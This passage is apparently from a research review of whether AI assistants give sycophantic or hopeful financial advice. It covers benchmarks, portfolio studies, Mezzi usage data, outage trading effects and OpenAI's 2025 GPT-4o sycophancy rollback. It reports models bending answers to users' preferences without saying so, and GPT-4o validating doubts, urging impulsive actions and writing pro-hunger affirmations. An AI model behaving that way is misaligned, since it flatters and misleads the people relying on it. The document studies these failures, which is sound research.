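To rule out sycophancy, Cho and Koshiyama varied whether the scenario was about "a person", "you" (meaning the model) or a close friend who wants advice. Changing the person had an effect of less than two points in the models they tested, and they conclude that the bias doesn't come from sycophancy.

That conclusion is too strong. If the two points refer to Skew, as the rest of the analysis suggests, the test would miss the effect it was designed to detect. Suppose a model raises a friend's chance of success from 50% to 60% and lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. The forecast has become ten points more hopeful, but the two numbers still add up to 100, so Skew stays at zero. The prompts also contain no statement that the user owns the business or wants it to succeed. Comparing the forecasts a model gives to an owner and to a short seller would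 avoid both problems.

Adding a sentence of good or bad news had a larger effect. Good news, such as the founder having ten years of experience in the industry, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. This greater response to good news looks more like optimism than anything in the Skew scores. But a founder's experience is relevant to a start-up's chances, and nobody checked that the good and bad sentences were equally strong evidence. A fair test would pair good and bad facts that are equally informative, judged by real outcomes.

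In a small trial, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models for recommendations instead of probabilities. Each model rated how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. Six of the seven had negative scores, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models cautious. The lowest score was −70, for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that its two ratings added up to only 30 out of a possible 200. The model was reluctant to recommend either course, which isn't the same as preferring the safer one.

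### Financial questions from users with preferences

*The Price of Agreement* does put a user in the prompt. It gave models questions with known right answers about company filings, and tried several ways of leading them to wrong answers. In one, the user rejected the model's first answer and told it to try again. In another, the user also suggested a wrong answer. In a third, the prompt included invented beliefs, preferences or past behaviour that conflicted with the right answer. The table shows how often five models were right on one set of questions, FinanceBench.

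| Model | No pressure | User objects | User suggests a wrong answer | User has conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 73% | 70% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 stayed accurate when the user objected, but its accuracy fell by 38 points when the prompt contained conflicting preferences. Irrelevant personal details lowered it by only four points, so the content of the preferences mattered. On a benchmark that tested only whether models give in to objections, GPT-5.2 would have seemed very resistant to sycophancy.

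The pattern has exceptions. On a second set of questions, where models had to find the evidence themselves, preferences again lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 67% to 52%. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% with the preferences and 65% without them, while a wrong suggestion from the user cut its accuracy to 44%.

Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing the effect of what a user wants to be true, but a preference isn't necessarily a hope. Some of the invented preferences were quite technical. If a user prefers to calculate a ratio in a particular way, a model that follows this preference may be marked wrong for doing what the user asked. But the models often didn't mention the influence of the user's preferences, and GPT-5.2 acknowledged it in only 26% of its FinanceBench answers. The questions were also about facts already in the filings. Forecasts leave more room for judgment,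 so preferences might influence them more, but this test can't confirm that.

A model can also follow users' feelings when it chooses investments for them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 products. They fitted statistical models to find which facts about the clients best predicted the recommendations. The client's stated tolerance for risk had 88% of the predictive weight for the share in stocks with GPT-4o and 55% with GPT-5.4. Age and the time until the client needed the money usually ranked second, far behind risk tolerance, and income had little weight.

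It is sensible for advisers to consider a client's tolerance for risk, but they are also supposed to consider whether the client can afford a loss. Ross and Lo point out that people overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising. A saver who feels hopeful after a good year might therefore describe themselves as aggressive, and the assistant might recommend a riskier portfolio. The saver's hope would then have changed the advice, even though the assistant made no false forecast.

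### Index funds or Nvidia?

Whether assistants recommend exciting stocks over dull index funds depends mostly on the question they are asked. If they had learned to sell hope, as some fund companies do, we might expect them to favor the exciting stocks.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults describe their finances and ask for advice in their own words. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year until old age. Its advice put an average of about 65% of their money in stocks, nearly all of it in diversified funds. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people held some individual stocks, but these made up 2% to 3% of their wealth. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

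Choukhmane and colleagues show one exchange in full. A simulated 22-year-old who earns $29,480 a year wants to "get my money up", preferably slowly and fairly safely. GPT-5.2 recommends building an emergency fund, paying off expensive debt, and then investing in a broad index fund or a fund that becomes safer as retirement approaches, while keeping fees low. A critic of active funds would give similar advice.

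People had not asked for much of this advice. In 84% of its answers, the model raised the need for savings that are easy to withdraw, though only 6% of people had mentioned the subject. It also told people to save so much that, in a standard economic model, the advice would make sense only if they valued spending next year more than spending today. An assistant that mainly tried to please users would probably have told them they could spend more.

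Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found nearly the opposite in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, the working paper behind ThinkAdvisor's report of a ChatGPT portfolio with nearly a fifth of its money in Nvidia. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended only a few assets and favoured large companies whose shares had recently risen. According to a summary with the same title, semiconductor companies made up an average of 41% of the portfolios, and Gemini typically picked only four or five stocks. The chosen companies had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company.

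The difference probably comes from the prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues' participants asked how to invest their savings, while Carlin and colleagues asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over the next year. An index fund can't do that, so the models picked stocks. Over six months the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points. Adjusting for the kinds of companies they held reduced the advantage to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

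In an informal test for *What Five AIs Told Me About 2026's Best Investment*, Snowball (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity in December 2025 which type of asset would probably earn the highest return in 2026. All five answered without challenging the question, though nobody could know the answer. A careful adviser would have questioned the request first, since most professional managers fail to beat the index. An assistant that accepts the premise in this way can give a confident story about Nvidia to someone looking for hope, and recommend index funds to someone who asks how to save.

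In a test that offered only ready-made portfolios, most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, although some newer models recommended riskier ones. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes the test, in which nine models and 190 advisers chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. After 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious model's advice and £230,700 under the average adviser's. An adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of that difference.

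Cautious portfolios are some evidence that assistants don't push users toward whatever sounds most exciting, but they don't show that the forecasts behind them are accurate. A model could forecast a return of 2.2% a month from stocks and still recommend bonds, because it has learned that advisers should be careful with other people's money.

### What a better prompt can fix

Several of these studies tried to correct a model's errors by changing the prompt, which users can do even though they can't retrain the model. Most of these corrections worked only partly.

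Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, to use a formal model, and to avoid known human biases. Including a summary of a study showing how investors rely too much on recent returns was most effective. It reduced the model's own reliance on recent returns by about 40%.

General warnings are harder to judge. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and that it should correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias, but they are comparing this 3.5-point fall with a Skew of +10, which measures something different. The scenarios have no known answers, so the lower estimates may be less accurate than the original ones. The model may simply have lowered its estimates in response to the warning, whether or not they were too high.

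Giving the assistant the relevant statistic seems more reliable. *OptimismBench* included 15 questions that stated the odds, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. All the models repeated the right figure, and their Skew was zero. These questions hardly required a forecast, and a real user may not know the statistic. But someone asking about a fallen stock could ask the assistant to find out how often similar stocks recovered before it gives its own estimate.

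Removing the user's preferences from the prompt also helps. In *The Price of Agreement*, a second model read each prompt and deleted anything that might bias the answer. On FinanceBench, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 24% to 61%, though both remained well below their scores without pressure. Users can do some of this themselves by asking about a stock without saying they own it.

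Giving models more information doesn't always improve their advice. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web, the portfolios became more diversified, but risk tolerance still accounted for 51% of GPT-5.4's predictive weight on stocks, down from 55%. The three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Choukhmane and colleagues used a detailed prompt that listed the person's finances, stated what returns to expect, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. This brought the advice on saving closer to economic theory, but the model still didn't rebalance portfolios as markets moved.

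Carlin and colleagues tried limiting risk directly. A portfolio's beta measures how strongly it tends to move with the market, and a portfolio with a beta of 1 rises and falls about as much as the market does. Without a limit, the models chose portfolios with an average beta of 1.6. When the prompt required a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, they kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

Users can also ask about success and failure in separate chats and combine the answers. Doing this with GPT-5.4-mini's average answers lowers the estimated chance of success from 57% to 51%. But if the model has also learned to tell users what they hope for, both answers will be skewed toward success and the combined estimate will still be too high.

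## Assistants in use: what users were told and what they did

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, tracked what investors asked an AI assistant and what they bought afterwards. Her data come from Mezzi, a US wealth platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She thought the assistant might give sound advice about spreading risk, make picking stocks easier and more tempting, or flatter investors' existing beliefs and change nothing.

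The outcome was closest to sound advice. After investors began using the assistant, the share of their new purchases that went to index funds rather than individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, puts this increase at about 23% of the earlier average, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%. Gupta supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, so his account isn't independent, but it gives many details of the 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers behind the result. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, and the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of answers. When the investor didn't mention a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

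An assistant that had learned to promote exciting stocks would have done the opposite. One that only repeated users' ideas would have recommended funds about as often as users asked about them.

### Comparing early and late starters

Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Investors started using the assistant in different months, so she could compare the change in a new user's purchases with the change over the same months among investors who hadn't started yet. Suppose one investor starts in March, and index funds rise from 30% to 42% of her purchases. Over the same months, the share rises from 30% to 34% for an investor who won't start until September, perhaps because a market scare has made investors warier of single stocks. The early starter's share would probably have risen by those four percentage points anyway, so the estimated effect of the assistant is eight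 percentage points. The overall result averages many such comparisons.

The method assumes that without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Gupta reports that their purchases were not diverging beforehand, and that the effect appeared in the month of adoption and was still present nine months later. But investors chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who resolves in March to sort out their finances might open the assistant and switch to index funds in the same week, and the data would look the same as if the assistant had persuaded them to switch.

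A change that investors didn't choose helps to separate the assistant's influence from investors' own resolve to be sensible. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every question, to encourage recommendations of specific investments. It withdrew the change in January. Explicit recommendations to buy rose from 18% of answers to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions, then fell by the same amount. Investors' own resolve can't easily explain both movements. Seasonal buying around the new year might explain them, unless customers who weren't using the assistant showed no such rise and fall.

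Gupta also reports that 36% of answers containing a recommendation to buy were followed by a purchase within ten trading days. Some of those investors would have bought anyway, so the figure overstates the assistant's influence. Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, claims in *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026) that about half of members followed the recommendations and that their risk-adjusted returns improved by roughly 15%.

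### What better diversification was worth

Baldinger measures the benefit by return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a well-diversified one with the same risk. It can be written as

$$\text{return loss} = S\sigma - \mu$$

where $\mu$ is how much the portfolio should beat a safe account on average, $\sigma$ is how widely its returns vary, and $S$ is the extra return that a diversified portfolio earns for each point of variation.

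Suppose the whole market is expected to return 6 percentage points a year more than a bank account, with returns that typically vary by 20 points, so $S$ is 6/20, or 0.3. An investor with a handful of stocks and some cash might face the same 20 points of variation but expect to earn only 4.5 points more than the bank account. Much of that variation comes from events at single companies, and investors earn nothing extra on average for a risk they could have spread across more stocks. The return loss is 0.3 × 20 − 4.5, or 1.5 points a year.

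Adopting the assistant reduced return loss by 0.43 points on average and by 1.01 points for investors with less diversified portfolios. On $1 million of investments, the average reduction is worth $4,300 a year. This expected gain is calculated from investors' holdings, and random variation in returns could easily obscure it in any one year.

### How far the result reaches

Mezzi's typical customer, according to Prior, is between 40 and 70 and worth more than $1 million. Younger investors with less money might ask different questions and ignore different advice. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it.

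Mezzi's assistant also differs from ordinary ChatGPT because the company gives it instructions and details of the customer's holdings. Jain describes Mezzi as a fiduciary adviser, legally bound to act in the client's interest. Mezzi's instructions could explain some of the preference for index funds, but probably not all of it, because GPT-5.2 also recommended diversified funds when Choukhmane and colleagues gave it ordinary people's questions about their savings. The concentrated portfolios in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* came from asking models to pick stocks, which most of Mezzi's customers apparently weren't doing.

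The study provides much less evidence about hopeful forecasts. The 90% figure covers prompts that don't name a stock, and the owner of a stock that has fallen 52% would name it. An assistant could tell that owner to put new money into an index fund and still give the old stock a 75% chance of recovery. Baldinger's main results are about what investors bought, so they are strong evidence against the idea that AI promotes stock-picking, but only weak evidence against the idea that it makes sycophantically optimistic forecasts.

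In her data, investors were more likely to follow answers that drew on details of their own portfolio, for instance by citing a large holding as the reason to buy a fund. Other personal information, such as the investor's preferences, had no detectable effect, which suggests that people don't follow an assistant just because it seems to know and like them. However, the details were not randomly assigned, so they may not be what persuaded investors. An investor with a badly lopsided portfolio may both hear more about it and have better reason to act.

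One Vanguard fund, VTI, which holds nearly the whole US stock market, received 54% of the assistant's recommendations, although it has only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suspects that the models learned this from Reddit, which has a large community of Vanguard enthusiasts. A popular, cheap and very broad fund is a fine choice for a single investor, but similar advice to millions of people about individual stocks could make them all trade in the same direction.

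### When ChatGPT stops working

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) looked for signs of such herding by studying trading during ChatGPT outages. In 2023 and 2024, 21 full outages overlapped with US trading hours, lasting 101 minutes on average. The study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, across 2,340 stocks. It identifies small investors' trades by their prices, because brokers often execute these orders away from the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote.

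During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Xiaoxue He tested this result by treating each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. With those dates, the drops were no longer statistically significant, though the drop in the number of trades came fairly close (t = −1.64, against −2.40 for the real outages).

Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns accounted for 11.4% of their variation across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. Volatility fell by about 9%, and its market-wide component fell by 27.5%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns mistakes that would otherwise cancel out into a risk for the whole market.

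The evidence of overreaction comes only from selling. After small investors sold a stock heavily, its price normally kept falling for several minutes but recovered over the next three to five days, which suggests that they had sold too hastily. The recovery was weaker after selling during ChatGPT outages, as expected if ChatGPT had encouraged some of the hasty selling.

After heavy buying in normal periods, prices were slightly higher five days later, although that could be chance. If ChatGPT had spread false hope, they should have fallen. Buying during outages also did worse over three days than buying at other times. So if ChatGPT caused investors to overreact in these two years, it apparently made them too quick to sell.

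That interpretation is uncertain because Xiaoxue He had no access to prompts, answers or individual accounts. An outage also affects professionals who use ChatGPT, and some small investors may have switched to another assistant. The sample includes only ordinary company shares, so it wouldn't show a purchase of VTI. Baldinger's investors could therefore have become better diversified while people who traded single stocks with ChatGPT's help became more alike.

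Other researchers have found benefits. Xiaoxue He describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that also used outages and concluded that ChatGPT helps small investors trade on better information. Even-Tov and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, investors' holdings became more correlated with one another and their portfolios became more volatile, but their risk-adjusted performance did not change. This agrees with Baldinger's finding that access to AI improves diversification.

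Social media may be different. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found that after investors' online discussions adopted AI, trading grew heavier, volatility rose and returns became more lottery-like, meaning a small chance of a very large gain. Lottery-like stocks are the most likely to attract people who buy out of hope. But AI may have spread first in discussions of stocks where these changes had already begun, and Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that the relationship depends on the setting.

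### What investors ask

People rarely seem to use an assistant mainly to predict the future. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) analysed more than 40,000 questions that customers of the trading app Public asked its chatbot, Alpha. Customers most often asked it to explain or interpret something, with questions such as "How healthy are their margins?" They also frequently asked it to find stocks that met certain criteria, such as recent financial performance.

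This limits the harm that inflated odds can do, since an assistant can't inflate a probability nobody has asked for. But a flattering description of a company's margins can raise a shareholder's hopes without containing a forecast, and tests that ask only for probabilities would miss it.

In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of questions, drawn from user data on one of China's largest AI platforms. HEC Paris puts the total at more than 1.7 million stock-related queries. The more positive the answers about a stock, the better it tended to perform that day relative to its expected return, particularly when users had given the answers good feedback.

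Fan Wu, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and doesn't independently influence trading. Echoing the market's mood or following trends is different from being hopeful. The link with feedback has several possible causes. Users may like answers that match the current mood, or they may act on answers they trust and push the price up. Comparing ratings from people who owned the stock with ratings from people who had bet against it would show whether users were rewarding hope.

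The advice also depended on who asked. Choukhmane and colleagues found that prompts written by men tended to produce more aggressive investment recommendations and greater simulated wealth, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The models might have been responding to real differences in finances or to more confident writing. Not all of the advice was reassuring. MIT Sloan reports that the models advised people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when those people had savings.

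### How many investors use AI?

Published answers range from about one in seven to more than three in four. YouGov reports one of the lowest figures, for Americans who invest without a financial adviser. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* reports one of the highest, from a survey by BridgeWise, a company that sells AI investment tools.

| Source of the figure | Who answered | Share using AI |
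|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US investors without a current adviser | 14% |
| Blankespoor and colleagues | 2,175 investors from a survey site and a trading app | 47% |
| MIT Sloan | US and UK adults, on whether they had ever asked AI for financial advice | More than half |
| Surveys cited by Baldinger | Investors | 54–70% |
| InvestmentNews | 2,100 people in 19 countries | 78% |

Much of the disagreement may come from surveys counting different things. In Blankespoor and colleagues' survey, 47% of investors had used AI for financial information or investment decisions, but 41% of those users did so rarely and only 32% at least once a week. Weekly users were therefore about 15% of everyone surveyed, close to YouGov's 14%. About half of the respondents also came from Public, which has its own chatbot, and the survey dates from 2024. The commercial surveys also involve a conflict of interest, because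 companies that sell AI tools benefit from reports of widespread use.

These figures count users, so they can't show whether AI made them richer or poorer. Asking people whether they lost money after taking AI advice wouldn't show this either. Anyone who bought shares just before the market fell would report a loss, however good the advice was, and few people know what they would have done without it. Baldinger's trading records avoid both problems because they show how much risk people took and make it possible to compare users with investors who hadn't yet started using AI.

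Error rates can be equally hard to interpret. InvestmentNews' *AI-savvy younger investors are changing what advisors need to deliver* quotes an industry source as saying that their own team's research found error rates above 85% when general-purpose models did investment analytics. The examples are calculations, such as the tax consequences of selling at a loss. Mistakes in these could cost an investor a lot of money, but they suggest optimism only if they tend to make the investment look better.

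### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one case in which approval data probably made an assistant worse. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and describes the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a fuller one three days later.

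According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of the model's memory of past chats and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards for qualities such as whether answers were correct, safe and well liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

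This matches the theory that a preference for pleasing answers can stay hidden until a developer changes the balance of rewards. But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Three kinds of check failed to stop the release:

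- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' positive reactions.

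The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

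Those users mostly received agreement, and some of it was far from hopeful. OpenAI writes that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also says it endorsed harmful ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions praise for a bad business plan or any inflated forecast. Urging impulsive actions is the behaviour closest to bad financial advice, but OpenAI doesn't say what the actions were.

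OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help where people eventually find out whether the advice was good. It would help less with stock forecasts, because a bad forecast can look right by luck.

### Written rules and tests of compliance

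The updated GPT-4o violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Such rules can influence training directly. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when choosing rewards, and Anthropic has a model use the principles in Claude's constitution to compare answers. But when a rule is only one of several rewards, the others can outweigh it. In April 2025, OpenAI's list also included whether users liked the answers.

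Developers therefore need to measure whether models follow the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests intended to measure how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The Model Spec covers honesty, factuality, personality and style, among many other subjects, so an overall score could hide a weakness in any one of them. Grading answers one at a time for honesty would also miss a forecast that shifts with the user's hopes. Finding that shift requires comparing what the model tells users with opposite hopes, such as a stock's owner and a short seller.
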